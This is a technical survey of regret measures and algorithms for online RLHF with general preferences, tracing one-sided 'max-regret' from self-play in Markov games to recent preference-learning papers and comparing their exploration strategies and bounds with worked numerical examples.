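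An even mixture of two policies can be much better than either policy alone. In the cycle, suppose the first policy gives A with probability 2/3 and B with 1/3, while the second gives B with probability 1/3 and C with 2/3. Their even mixture is uniform, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time, so the regret of Saha and Krishnamurthy is zero. But the first policy has a gap of 0.1, because it wins 40% of its comparisons against A or C, and the second has a gap of 0.2, because it wins 30% against B. Max-regret therefore grows by 0.1 per round and full regret by 0.3. If the learner uses these two policies throughout, the regret of Dudík and colleagues is also zero in expectation for any fixed comparator, while Average-Nash regret is 0.3T.

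This problem disappears when the learner draws both responses independently from the same policy, because the mixture is then that policy. Saha and Krishnamurthy's main algorithm does this, so half of its bound also bounds unregularized max-regret, averaged over prompts. But the bound grows with the square root of the number of possible actions, which may be small for a search engine with a short list of candidate rankings but is enormous for a language model, where each possible response is an action.

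All of these measures evaluate the probabilities with which a learner chooses its actions, and Saha and Krishnamurthy explain why a best-response measure has to do this. If the comparator could be chosen after the learner drew its two responses, it could beat them in every round. In the cycle, even a learner that samples from the exact equilibrium would then have a regret of 0.3 in rounds where the two responses differ and 0.6 in rounds where they are the same. Max-regret avoids this because the choice of opponent can depend on the policy but not on the response drawn from it.

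A learner can keep its regret low against a fixed comparator under weaker assumptions than against a changing one. Best-response regret, which uses a changing comparator, can grow more slowly than T only under realizability, the assumption that the learner's set of candidate preference models includes the true one. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without this assumption a learner can still keep its regret low against every fixed policy in a given set. An algorithm by Dudík and colleagues does this even when an adversary chooses the preferences, but it needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies in the set. The max-regret bounds of Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both assume realizability, so they do not cover a learner whose candidate models all misrepresent the raters' preferences.

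## Why theorists came to score only one player

Lee and colleagues trace max-regret to five papers on self-play, in which a learner trains by playing both sides of a game. Two of the papers define regret for the max-player alone, and the other three score both players. The one-sided definition appeared in 2021, in a method for learning games with very many states. The reason Lee and colleagues give for it, that developers deploy only one policy, came later.

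### Markov games and the regret of both players

All five papers are about Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a Markov game, two players play for a fixed number of steps. At each step they see the current state, choose their actions at the same time and receive a reward, which the max-player tries to raise and the min-player tries to lower. Their actions also affect which state comes next. Go is a special case in which the players take turns and the only reward comes at the end.

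The preference game is one of the simplest Markov games. It has one step, the prompt is the state, the responses are the actions, and the expected reward is the probability that the first response wins. But it has a symmetry that Markov games generally lack. In a Markov game the players can have different actions, like an attacker and a defender, so their equilibrium policies can differ and the value of the game need not be 1/2.

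In *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish controlling one player, where the learner tries to keep its regret low against an arbitrary opponent, from controlling both, where it looks for an equilibrium. In the second task, the learner's error is the duality gap, the sum of both players' shortfalls. Regret against an arbitrary opponent is a poor measure of a policy if that opponent is weak. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note that the 2002 R-max algorithm has a regret guarantee against arbitrary opponents, which does not limit how many games the learner needs to find an equilibrium.

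Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound of order √T for self-play in general Markov games. They compare each policy with the best response to that particular policy, so the opponent can change from one play of the game to the next. Let μ_k and ν_k be the two players' policies in the k-th play, and V(μ, ν) the expected total reward. Their regret after K plays is

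regret(K) = Σ_k [max over μ of V(μ, ν_k) − min over ν of V(μ_k, ν)]

This is full regret without a penalty. The max-player's one-sided gap is one of its two parts, but Bai and Jin always add the parts together.

Scoring both players suited their algorithm, which gives the players equal roles. The learner keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every value. The max-player uses the upper estimates and the min-player uses the lower ones, so each is optimistic about its own chances and explores. Lee and colleagues also cite this paper for the idea that the min-player often only gathers information, but that does not describe this algorithm.

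Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, use the same two-sided gap but study how many plays it takes to bring the gap below a chosen ε. They also show why a learner should not train each player separately to do well against any opponent. In a Markov game, finding a best response to a fixed but unknown opponent can be as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. Finding an equilibrium through self-play is easier because the learner chooses both policies. This difficulty does not arise in the preference game, which has only one step.

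Liu and colleagues returned to regret, using Bai and Jin's two-sided definition. So three of the five papers that Lee and colleagues credit with the one-sided notion score both players. Any bound on full regret also bounds max-regret, so the older results are relevant even though the measure did not come from them.

### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, define regret for the max-player alone:

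regret(K) = Σ_k [V\* − min over ν of V(μ_k, ν)]

where V\* is the value of the game. If V\* is 1/2 and both players pay a penalty, this is regularized max-regret.

They were trying to solve a technical problem. When a game has too many states to store a value for each, the learner has to choose from a set of candidate functions that estimate the values. Earlier algorithms gave the players equal roles, as Bai and Jin did, and this works only under a strong assumption called optimistic closure. The assumption holds for small games and some linear models but fails in many practical applications. Jin, Liu and Yu avoid it by giving the players different jobs. In each play, their algorithm does the following:

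1. Among the candidate functions that fit the data so far, find the one with the highest equilibrium value. The main player uses its equilibrium policy.
2. Among the candidates that fit the data on how that policy fares, find the one under which it does worst. The second player, the exploiter, uses the best response according to that function.
3. Play the two policies against each other and record what happens.
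4. Discard candidates that no longer fit.

With high probability, the value from step 1 is at least the true value of the game, and the score from step 2 is at most what the main player can guarantee. The difference is therefore at least the main player's gap. If the difference is large, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong about the game these policies are about to play, so playing it produces data that help correct the error. If the difference is small, the main player is near equilibrium and the learner can stop. Jin, Liu and Yu prove that the main player's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of plays, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states.

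Theorists took the exploiter from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The exploiter's job is to find weaknesses in the main policy, so it would make little sense to score the exploiter too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and the main policy gives A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each. Without a penalty, the best response is to always answer C. This holds the main policy to a win rate of 49.7%, so its gap is 0.003. But "always C" loses 80% of its comparisons with B, so the exploiter's own gap is 0.3. As the main policy approaches the even mixture, its gap shrinks toward zero while the exploiter's stays at 0.3. Full regret, which counts both gaps, would therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds even though the learner had nearly solved the game.

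A KL penalty removes most of this problem. At η = 10 with a uniform reference policy, the best response to the same main policy chooses A, B and C 33.3%, 32.3% and 34.3% of the time, and its own gap is about 0.0001. In a regularized game, an exact exploiter approaches the equilibrium along with the main player, so scoring it would add little regret. The original case for leaving the second player out is therefore weaker in RLHF than in the games for which Jin, Liu and Yu designed the method. It still applies when the second player doesn't play a best response, for instance when it picks responses whose results are hard to predict.

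Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) use the same one-sided regret in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Their main player draws a value function at random, favoring those that fit the data and predict a high value, instead of always taking the most optimistic one. They call the second player, which assists the main one, the "booster". They credit the unequal roles to Jin, Liu and Yu and to a 2021 paper by Huang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues leave the Huang paper out of their list of five.

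### How the measure reached RLHF

Wei Xiong and Tong Zhang, who co-wrote the booster paper, then worked on RLHF with Ye and colleagues. In that work, the first policy is again called the "main agent", and the second is now called the "enhancer". The game now has only one step, its value is 1/2 by symmetry, the reward is a noisy label, and a KL penalty applies to both players. The goal is to find a main policy with a one-sided gap of at most ε. When the penalty is negligible, such a policy wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with any opponent.

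Dudík and colleagues and Wang, Liu and Jin had already studied learning from general preferences, but without the penalty. Their algorithms also update the policy after every comparison. Ye and colleagues consider this infeasible for language models, so they collect a large batch of comparisons between updates. They prove that, with high probability, the main policy from at least one batch has a one-sided gap of at most ε, and they propose using a validation set to choose the best policy. Their theorem does not add up the gaps across batches.

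Wu and colleagues took that step. They summed the gap from Ye and colleagues over the rounds and called the total "regret". Two of them, Chengshuai Shi and Cong Shen, also co-wrote the booster paper. Wu and colleagues wrote that the earlier result implies a regret of order √T, although a theorem about one good policy does not by itself limit the gaps of the other policies. They gave no argument for leaving out the second player. Lee and colleagues kept the definition, extended it to other penalties, named it max-regret and explained the choice.

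By contrast, Yang et al. and Nayak et al. score both players, although Lee et al. list Nayak et al.'s work among earlier analyses of max-regret.

Full regret suits the games that Yang and colleagues consider. The two players can have different actions and reference policies, so a good policy for one is not necessarily good for the other. Yang and colleagues also want the players to update in parallel. They criticize an earlier method with unequal roles because it has to solve a Markov game inside another optimization problem. They also extend their algorithm to games with many players whose interests aren't strictly opposed, where no player is the obvious main one.

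| Work | Game | Players scored | What the main result bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Jin | Markov | Both | Regret |
| Bai and colleagues | Markov | Both | Plays needed for a gap of ε |
| Liu and colleagues | Markov | Both | Regret, and plays needed for a gap of ε |
| Jin, Liu and Yu | Markov | Max-player | Regret, and plays needed for a gap of ε |
| Xiong and colleagues | Markov | Max-player | Regret |
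| Ye and colleagues | Preference, KL penalty | Max-player | Gap of one policy in the run |
| Yang and colleagues | One-step and Markov, optional KL penalty | Both | Regret |
| Nayak and colleagues | One-step and Markov, KL penalty | Both | Regret |
| Wu and colleagues | Preference, KL penalty | Max-player | Regret |
| Lee and colleagues | Preference, any strongly convex penalty | Max-player | Regret |

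Research on these games continues outside RLHF. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies how to learn from a fixed set of past plays in multi-step games. The two players again have separate sets of actions.

### Only one policy is deployed

Lee and colleagues justify the one-sided measure on the grounds that, after training, the developer releases the max-player's policy and has no further use for the min-player's. Full regret adds the two players' gaps together, so it cannot show how good the released policy is. If the gaps in a round add up to 0.1, the max-player's gap could be anything from 0 to 0.1.

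Both Bai and Jin, and Liu and colleagues, also describe policies as "deployed", meaning that the algorithm plays them during training. The learner deploys both policies in every round in that sense, so scoring both is reasonable. The argument for scoring only one depends on the other sense of the word, releasing a model to users.

Neither Jin, Liu and Yu nor Xiong and colleagues used this argument. They say only that they focus on the max-player and that the same method works for the min-player with the roles reversed. One model is enough in RLHF, but in an ordinary Markov game a developer might well need both policies, for instance to defend a network and to test its defenses.

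### One good policy makes a good pair

A low gap for one policy is enough to give an approximate equilibrium, even though an equilibrium is a pair of policies. Ye and colleagues show this by pairing the main policy with a copy of itself. The pair's duality gap is the sum of the two players' one-sided gaps, which are equal by symmetry. If the main policy's gap is at most ε, the pair's duality gap is therefore at most 2ε, and forming the pair requires no more labels.

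The argument fails when the game isn't symmetric. Suppose the max-player chooses Top or Bottom and the min-player chooses Left or Right. The reward is 0.6 for Top and Left, 0.9 for Top and Right, 0.5 for Bottom and Left, and 0.2 for Bottom and Right. Top is always better for the max-player, so the equilibrium is Top and Left, with a value of 0.6. A learner whose max-player always plays Top has no one-sided gap, but if its min-player always plays Right, the min-player has a gap of 0.3. The min-player can't copy the max-player because Top isn't one of its actions, so the learner has to train the min-player as well. When Jin, Liu and Yu say their results extend to the min-player "by symmetry", they mean that one can run the algorithm again with the roles swapped, using the same number of samples.

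RLHF can lose its symmetry too. If the two players had different reference policies or penalties, their equilibrium policies would generally differ. A judge that favors the first response it sees can also break the symmetry. Suppose the judge adds five percentage points to the first response's chances in every comparison, so that it picks the first of two identical responses 55% of the time. If the max-player's response always comes first, a policy's score against itself and the value of the game are both 0.55. Measuring a policy's gap from 1/2 would then make the policy look better than it is. Showing the responses in random order fixes this, because each player then benefits from the bias half the time. Ye and colleagues randomize the order in their preference model's data for this reason.

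### Freedom to explore

Because a learner is unsure about some responses, it sometimes has to compare them even though it expects them to lose. If both policies counted toward the regret, every such response from the second policy would increase it. Scoring only the first policy lets the learner use the second for whatever comparisons are most informative.

Scoring only one player also keeps the main policy simple. Ye and colleagues have the main agent play the equilibrium of the current best estimate, with no bonus for trying uncertain responses, and leave exploration to the enhancer. They say this matters in practice because developers can then train the main agent with existing preference optimization methods.

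The need to explore explains why some policy should go unscored, but not why only one player should be scored. Yang and colleagues score both players and still leave their exploratory policies out of the regret.

How well the second policy must play also depends on the game. Jin, Liu and Yu warn that a learner cannot find an equilibrium by playing against a very weak opponent, because that opponent may never take the actions that would reveal the learner's mistakes. Wu and colleagues nevertheless draw every second response from the fixed reference policy, π0. This can work in a preference game because π0 gives every allowed response some probability, and the KL penalty keeps the equilibrium policy from moving too far from π0.

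### No reward function

Max-regret can be defined using only the win probabilities, the penalties and the fact that the value is 1/2. This is an advantage over regret based on rewards, which makes no sense when preferences form cycles. Full regret shares this advantage because it doesn't need a reward either.

Even when a reward exists, max-regret does not reduce to the usual measure, the shortfall in regularized reward. Wu and colleagues note that they could also use the one-sided gap under the Bradley–Terry model, but they find the shortfall more convenient. Which policy is best can depend on the measure. Take two responses whose rewards differ by 1, so the better one wins 73% of the time, and let π0 give each half the time. At η = 1, the policy with the highest regularized reward gives the better response 73% of the time, while the equilibrium of the preference game gives it only 56%.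 A learner that always used the first policy would have no regret in regularized reward, but its max-regret would grow by 0.064 per round.

The difference comes from using the winning probability as the payoff, which Ye and colleagues say they chose "mostly for historical reasons". They mention an alternative, the logarithm of the odds of winning, log(P/(1 − P)). Under Bradley–Terry this equals the difference in reward, so the game splits into two problems of maximizing regularized reward. The one-sided gap would then equal the shortfall in regularized reward, and max-regret would generalize the older measure.

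That choice has some merit because log-odds have no upper limit, so near-certain wins can dominate the score. Raising a winning probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. A developer would probably care much more about the second improvement, and would need a great many labels to tell 99% from 99.9%.

### Comparing results across papers

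A shared measure makes algorithms easier to compare. Wu and colleagues could compare their bound with the earlier result of Ye and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues could ask whether regret can grow as slowly with penalties other than KL. This is a good reason to keep a definition that others have adopted, but it would have applied equally to full regret.

Wu and colleagues allow any finite set of candidate preference models that includes the true one. Lee and colleagues assume that preferences are determined by a matrix acting on known features of each response, and that those features are sufficiently varied. Both groups bound the same quantity, but under different assumptions, so the algorithm with the smaller bound is not necessarily better.

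### Who sees the uncounted response

Max-regret does not score the second response, even when users of a live product read it. Whether this hides any harm depends on where that response comes from. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, it comes from the reference policy, which the main policy should eventually outperform. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the enhancer samples four responses from the main policy and returns the winner of a small tournament between them, so its response will usually be better than one drawn directly from the main policy.

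These two designs would have the same max-regret if their main policies were equally good in every round, even though one would give users worse second responses than the other. A company that collects its labels from customers therefore needs a separate measure of the second response.

### Why add up the rounds?

The deployment argument also creates a problem for the people who make it, because if only the released policy matters, the gaps of the policies that the developer discarded should not count either.

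Suppose one learner has a gap of 0.3 for the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after that. Its max-regret is 300 + 9 = 309. Another has a gap of 0.03 in every round, for a max-regret of 300. The second has lower regret, but its final policy's gap is 30 times as large, so a developer who intends to release only the final model should prefer the first.

Sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to find a policy with a gap of at most ε, fits this goal more directly. Several papers in this line use it. Bai and colleagues made it their main target, and Ye and colleagues prove a bound on it. Jin, Liu and Yu prove a regret bound but add that the ultimate goal is a policy close to equilibrium, so the learner can stop as soon as it has one.

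There are still reasons to add up the gaps over rounds. If a developer releases updated models throughout training, every round's policy has users. A developer who doesn't know in advance how many labels the budget will allow may also want a learner that doesn't spend a long time on bad policies before producing a good one. Bai and Jin also point out that a regret bound leads to a bound on sample complexity. But the claim that only one policy is deployed justifies only scoring one player, so summing over rounds needs a separate justification.

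### How standard is it?

Lee and colleagues call max-regret the standard metric in theoretical work on online RLHF with general preferences, and cite Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Of the three papers, Lee's and Wu's use the cumulative measure, which adds up the gaps, while Ye's uses the gap itself.

These papers' choices of max-regret were not fully independent either. Two of the booster paper's five authors went on to work with Ye and colleagues, and another two with Wu and colleagues. This overlap doesn't undermine the results, but it makes the papers' agreement weaker evidence that max-regret is the best choice than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

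In KL-regularized games with noisy feedback more generally, usage is more evenly divided between scoring one player and scoring both. Yang and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues score both. Earlier accounts of this literature are also unclear about who proved what. Xiong and colleagues credit a paper by Bai and colleagues with a regret bound of order √T, but Liu and colleagues, a group that includes Bai and both coauthors, list no such bound for that paper's algorithms in their comparison.

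## Collecting comparisons when the second player is not scored

Max-regret leaves out the second response, so a learner can choose that response purely for what the comparison will reveal. Ye and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use this freedom differently, but most of their algorithms share one loop:

1. Fit the preference model by maximum likelihood, which means picking the candidate model that makes the observed labels most probable.
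2. Compute the regularized equilibrium of the game under the fitted model, and use it as the main policy.
3. Draw the first response from the main policy and the second from somewhere else.
4. Add the label to the data and repeat.

Step 2 requires an equilibrium oracle, a procedure that takes any preference function and returns its exact regularized equilibrium. The theorems assume that this oracle is available.

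The main policy is greedy because it is chosen as if the current estimate were correct. If the estimate wrongly rates a good response as poor, the main policy will seldom give that response. Its responses alone may then never yield the labels needed to correct the mistake, so the second response has to supply them.

### An opponent chosen for uncertainty

In Ye and colleagues' algorithm, the second response comes from the enhancer, the policy whose results against the main policy are hardest to predict from the data so far. They measure this with an information ratio. For a proposed match between two policies, it is the largest value, over all candidate models P, of

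|average of P − P̂ in the new match| / √(λ + total squared difference between P and P̂ in past matches)

where P̂ is the fitted model and λ is a small constant. The ratio is large when some candidate disagrees with the estimate about the new match but has agreed with it about the old ones. Suppose just one candidate differs from the estimate, by 0.2 and only on A against C. If the learner has never compared A with C, the ratio for "always A" against "always C" is 0.2/√λ, or 2 at λ = 0.01. After 25 batches of that comparison it is about 0.2.

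The eluder coefficient limits how long such surprises can continue. It is the largest total that the squared ratios, each capped at 1, could reach over any sequence of T matches. It grows much more slowly than T when a few comparisons are enough to predict many others, but it can be very large if every pair of responses has to be learned separately.

Their Theorem 2 says how much data is enough. Let T be the smallest number of batches that is at least twice the eluder coefficient, N the number of candidate models and δ the allowed probability of failure. If each batch contains

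m = 18·T·log(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ the main policy of some batch has a one-sided gap of at most ε. With an eluder coefficient of 10, a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 20 batches of about 490,000 comparisons, or 9.8 million in all. Halving ε quadruples the batch size and can also raise the number of batches, because the theorem sets λ to ε²/9.

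In the proof, the main policy's gap is at most the estimate's error in the match between the main policy and its true best response. The learner doesn't know that best response, but the enhancer maximizes the ratio, so its ratio is at least as high as the best response's. The squared ratios add up to at most T/2, so in some batch the enhancer's squared ratio is at most 1/2. In that batch, no opponent is very uncertain, including the best response, so a good fit to past data implies a small error in the main policy's match against it.

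None of this makes the enhancer a good policy. Ye and colleagues offer a variant that restricts the search to opponents close to the main policy. The permitted KL divergence shrinks as the uncertainty does. The restricted set still contains the true best response, and the enhancer also converges to the equilibrium. This variant would suit a company whose customers read both responses.

### Drawing the second response from the reference model

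Wu and colleagues drop the search for uncertain comparisons and always take the second response from π0. In an ordinary bandit problem this would usually be a bad idea, because a greedy learner can settle permanently on the wrong action.

It can work here because the KL penalty keeps the equilibrium policy's probability for any response within a factor of exp(η) of π0's, whatever the preference model. The equilibrium reweights π0 by exp(η·f(a)), where f(a) is a winning probability, so the weights and their average under π0 both lie between 1 and exp(η). Best responses have the same form, so the bound holds for them too.

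π0 therefore already samples every response the learner could need, though perhaps not often. If the estimate has a small average squared error on pairs drawn from π0, its error on pairs drawn from any two policies of this form is at most exp(2η) times as large. Without a penalty there is no such limit, because the best policy may always give a response that π0 almost never produces.

The factor exp(2η) is about 7 at η = 1, about 400 at η = 3 and nearly 500 million at η = 10. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether this kind of dependence on η is inherent to greedy sampling or an artifact of their proof.

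A small example suggests that some of the loss is real. Suppose a response R beats every other response every time, the others are evenly matched, and π0 gives R once in 10,000 answers. Until R appears in a comparison, the learner treats it as average and therefore equal to the other responses. Its main policy is then also π0, so R appears in one of the two positions about once in 5,000 rounds. The table shows the loss caused by this delay.

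| η | R's share at the true equilibrium | Gap before R appears | Expected max-regret before R appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | 0.00001 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.0014 | 7 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.058 | 290 |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 0.27 | 1,350 |

When regularization is strong, the learner loses almost nothing by overlooking a response that π0 rarely gives. Weakening the regularization makes that response dominate the equilibrium, but doesn't make sampling from π0 any more likely to produce it.

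The enhancer would try R almost immediately, because past comparisons provide no information about it. But it would have just as much reason to try any other response with unknown results. If π0 could also give 10,000 strange and useless responses, each needing its own comparisons, the enhancer might try many of them before reaching R.

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in simulations with six possible responses and η = 1. They found the enhancer too hard to compute, so they compared greedy sampling with a tournament among responses from the main policy. Regret grew at a similar rate under both methods and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. One of the two tournament settings had a single candidate, which is equivalent to drawing both responses from the main policy. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3. But with six responses and such small values of η, the simulations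 provide little evidence about rare responses under weak regularization.

### Covering features instead of responses

Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by assuming more about preferences. Each response to a prompt has a known feature vector φ, a list of d numbers with length at most 1. The probability that the first response wins is

μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂)

where μ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. That condition makes the score change sign when the responses swap places, so the two winning probabilities sum to 1.

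The model allows preference cycles even with two features. In one example, responses A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the score of one response against another is 1.6 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. With a logistic μ, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8.

The learner draws its second response from an exploration policy, ρ, that must cover every direction in feature space. For any vector v of length 1, the average of (φ·v)² over prompts and responses from ρ must be at least C_min, a positive constant. The averages for d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so C_min can't exceed 1/d. In the circle example, a uniform ρ reaches the maximum of 1/2. If ρ gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, C_min falls to 0.015, because the learner rarely sees responses that help it tell B from C.

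Only the second response needs this coverage. The main policy's gap depends on how its responses fare against any response an opponent might give, so the learner compares a first response from the main policy with a second from ρ.

Covering features is a weaker requirement than covering responses. If R's features are a combination of those of common responses, the learner can predict R's results without sampling it. But if R has a feature that no other response shares, ρ has to produce R itself, and using π0 as ρ would make C_min at most 1/10,000. When π0 covers the features well, it can serve as ρ. This algorithm then collects data in the same way as Wu and colleagues' algorithm, and the two differ mainly in the assumptions behind their guarantees.

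The learner also has to find ρ. Lee and colleagues show that it can choose ρ from a set of candidate exploration policies, using unlabeled prompts, and still get half of the best possible C_min. For this, 32·log(2dM/δ)/C_min² prompts are enough, where M is the number of candidates. With 100 features, 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and the best conceivable C_min of 0.01, that is about 4.9 million prompts. Another method needs no candidate policies. For each new prompt, it picks the response whose features the data so far cover least, but this requires searching all possible responses, and a language model has too many to search.

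They argue that the assumption is plausible in practice because developers already sample from several models or at several temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). This should produce varied text, but one would have to measure C_min on real features to find out whether the text covers every direction that affects people's preferences.

### Exploring first, then fixing the policy

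Lee and colleagues' second algorithm, explore-then-commit, replaces the shared loop with two phases. For the first T₀ rounds, it draws both responses from ρ. It then fits Θ once, computes the equilibrium once and uses that policy for both responses in all remaining rounds.

The fit penalizes the nuclear norm of Θ, the sum of its singular values, which favors low-rank matrices. When Θ has low rank, a few combinations of features decide most comparisons. With 100 features, an unrestricted Θ has 4,950 free parameters, while one of rank 2, the lowest possible nonzero rank, has only 197 and should therefore require fewer labels to fit.

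Explore-then-commit changes who receives exploratory responses. Over 10,000 rounds, greedy sampling draws 10,000 second responses from ρ or π0. Explore-then-commit with T₀ = 500 draws 1,000 exploratory responses, all at the start, and every later response comes from the learned policy. Max-regret excludes second responses, so it counts 500 of explore-then-commit's 1,000 exploratory responses and none of greedy sampling's 10,000, which makes greedy sampling appear to explore less.

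The learner ignores all labels after round T₀, so it can't correct a bad fit. It also has to choose T₀ in advance, and the recommended value depends on T, η, C_min and the rank. The guarantee applies only when T is at least of order d·r/C_min⁴, where 2r is an upper limit on the rank of Θ. With 100 features, r = 1 and the best possible coverage, that is ten billion rounds before other factors are included. This is a serious restriction because Lee and colleagues intend the method for problems with many features and relatively few labels.

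### When both players count

Yang and colleagues score both players, so their algorithm has to bring two policies close to equilibrium. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute both players' equilibrium policies under the current model. These are the policies that count toward regret.
2. Refit the model by minimizing its squared error on past data, minus a multiple of the gap that it assigns to the current pair.
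3. Compute each player's best response to the other's current policy under the new model.
4. Match each current policy with the best response to it, and record both results.

Exploration comes from the second step. The current pair has no gap under the old model, so rewarding a large gap pushes the new model toward possibilities the data have not ruled out in which the pair would be easy to beat. The best responses then test those possibilities.

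This method finds response R much sooner than drawing from π0 does. A model in which R always wins fits the existing labels as well as any other and gives the current policy a larger gap, so the refit selects it. At η = 10, the best response under that model produces R about 1.5% of the time, so R turns up within about 70 rounds on average, compared with 5,000 when drawing from π0. At η = 20, it produces R 69% of the time. The best response produces R more often as η rises, which is also when finding R matters more.

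One response in each match is therefore still exploratory and unscored, but Yang and colleagues have to account for both players' equilibrium policies. They need a separate comparison to test each policy in an asymmetric game. When the preference game is symmetric, their algorithm needs only one policy and one comparison per round, which makes it much like Ye and colleagues' main agent and enhancer.

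The methods still differ in their main policies. Ye and colleagues compute theirs from an unbiased fit, while Yang and colleagues carry the biased model into the next round. If R turns out to be useless, Yang and colleagues' scored policy will have produced it too often for a while. Yang and colleagues also assume numerical payoffs whose noise has the same distribution for every pair. Win-or-lose labels don't quite satisfy this, because a label is noisier for an even match than for a lopsided one.

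| Algorithm | Source of the second response | Equilibria to compute | Main assumption | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The most uncertain opponent | One per batch | The true model is among the candidates | Finding that opponent for a neural network |
| Wu and colleagues | π0 | One per label | The true model is among the candidates | Large η, if π0 rarely gives good responses |
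| Lee and colleagues, greedy | ρ | One per label | Known features, all covered by ρ | Small C_min |
| Lee and colleagues, explore-then-commit | ρ, then the final policy | One in total | The same, with a low-rank Θ | Short runs, or a bad first fit |
| Yang and colleagues, symmetric game | Best response under a biased model | One per round | Payoffs linear in known features of each pair | Refits that sum over all responses |

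### Running the loop on a language model

All five procedures need the equilibrium oracle, which can be hard to compute even for small games. Wu and colleagues used a fixed-point iteration. It starts from some policy, computes each response's winning probability against that policy, reweights π0 by the exponential of η times that probability, and repeats with the result. This converged in their simulations, but it can fail when the responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.8 and π0 is uniform. Near the equilibrium, each pass then multiplies a small error by about 0.173η, so the error shrinks if η is below 5.8, but at η = 10 it grows by 73% per pass and the iteration does not converge. The trouble that Lee and colleagues had at large η may well have the same cause. Yang and colleagues point to other solvers that approach the equilibrium at an exponential rate because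 of the KL penalty, though these still work with a full list of responses.

For language models, Ye and colleagues replace the oracle with a training method, self-play IPO. It samples two responses from the current policy and uses the fitted preference model to pick a winner. It then adjusts the policy so that the log ratio of its probability to π0's is higher for the winner than for the loser by a fixed margin. The exact minimizer of this loss is the regularized equilibrium. Real training only approximates it, and the theorems do not cover the remaining error because they assume an exact oracle.

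They also replace the enhancer with a four-response knockout tournament. This policy stays close to the main one, but it favors responses that win, whereas the theorem's enhancer favors responses whose results are uncertain. Picking the best of four can at most quadruple any response's probability, so R would still appear only about once in 2,000 rounds. The tournament also takes three extra comparisons, which should count toward the label budget if raters judge them.

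Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way for three iterations, each time refitting the preference model on all the data and restarting the policy from π0. The resulting model won 78% of comparisons with a model trained offline with IPO, as judged by the preference model that had supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, it won 17.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's own answers, compared with 9.4% for the offline model.

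They used a penalty coefficient of 0.1, which was the weakest of the three they tried and performed best. That corresponds to η = 10 here, which makes Wu and colleagues' factor of exp(2η) nearly 500 million. The effective penalty was even weaker because they averaged log-probabilities over the length of each response, which lets the total drift from π0 grow with length. Greedy sampling might still do well in such a run, but the bounded ratio gives little assurance of that.

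The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of second response contributed. The online model had fresh data from an improving policy as well as the tournament, and the offline models had neither. Separating the two effects would require running the same three iterations with both responses drawn from the main policy.

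## Proving that max-regret grows slowly

After t comparisons, a learner's estimate of a winning probability is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√t. If the one-sided gap is proportional to that error, max-regret over T rounds grows like the sum of 1/√t, or about 2√T. If the gap is proportional to the square of the error, max-regret grows like the sum of 1/t, or about log T. Over 10,000 rounds, the first sum is 199 and the second is 9.8. Over a million rounds, they are about 2,000 and 14.4.

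Proofs that max-regret grows slowly rely on a strongly convex penalty, which makes the gap at most proportional to the square of the error. Without a penalty, the gap can be proportional to the error itself.

### What an error costs

Suppose A beats B with probability 1/2 + h in the earlier game, where π0 gives the two responses equally often. With no penalty, if h is 0.01 but the learner estimates it at −0.01, the learner always answers B and has a gap of 0.01. Halving both h and the estimate halves the gap.

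Such mistakes are hard to avoid. After 2,500 comparisons of A with B, the standard error of the estimate is still 0.01, so about one learner in six would choose the wrong response. When h is close to 1/√T, the learner can't reliably tell the two apart for much of the run. Each wrong choice adds about 1/√T to the regret, so the total is of order √T. Wu and colleagues cite lower bounds of this order for ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no penalty.

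With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives A exp(ηh) times as often as B, so a small error in h changes the policy only slightly. In this game the best response to any policy is the true equilibrium policy. The gap is therefore the KL divergence between the learner's policy and the equilibrium, divided by η. For small errors this is about

(η/2)·p(1 − p)·(error in h)²

where p is the probability that the equilibrium policy answers A. At η = 10, mistaking 0.01 for −0.01 gives a gap of 0.0005, a twentieth of what it was without the penalty. Halving both numbers cuts the gap to a quarter.

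The benefit fades as regularization weakens. At η = 1,000 and h = 0.01, the equilibrium policy answers A about 22,000 times as often as B. A learner that has the wrong sign for h answers B almost every time, and its gap is again 0.01. Some of the theorems below therefore give two bounds, one logarithmic in T but proportional to η, and one that grows like √T but does not depend on η.

### The proof for a KL penalty

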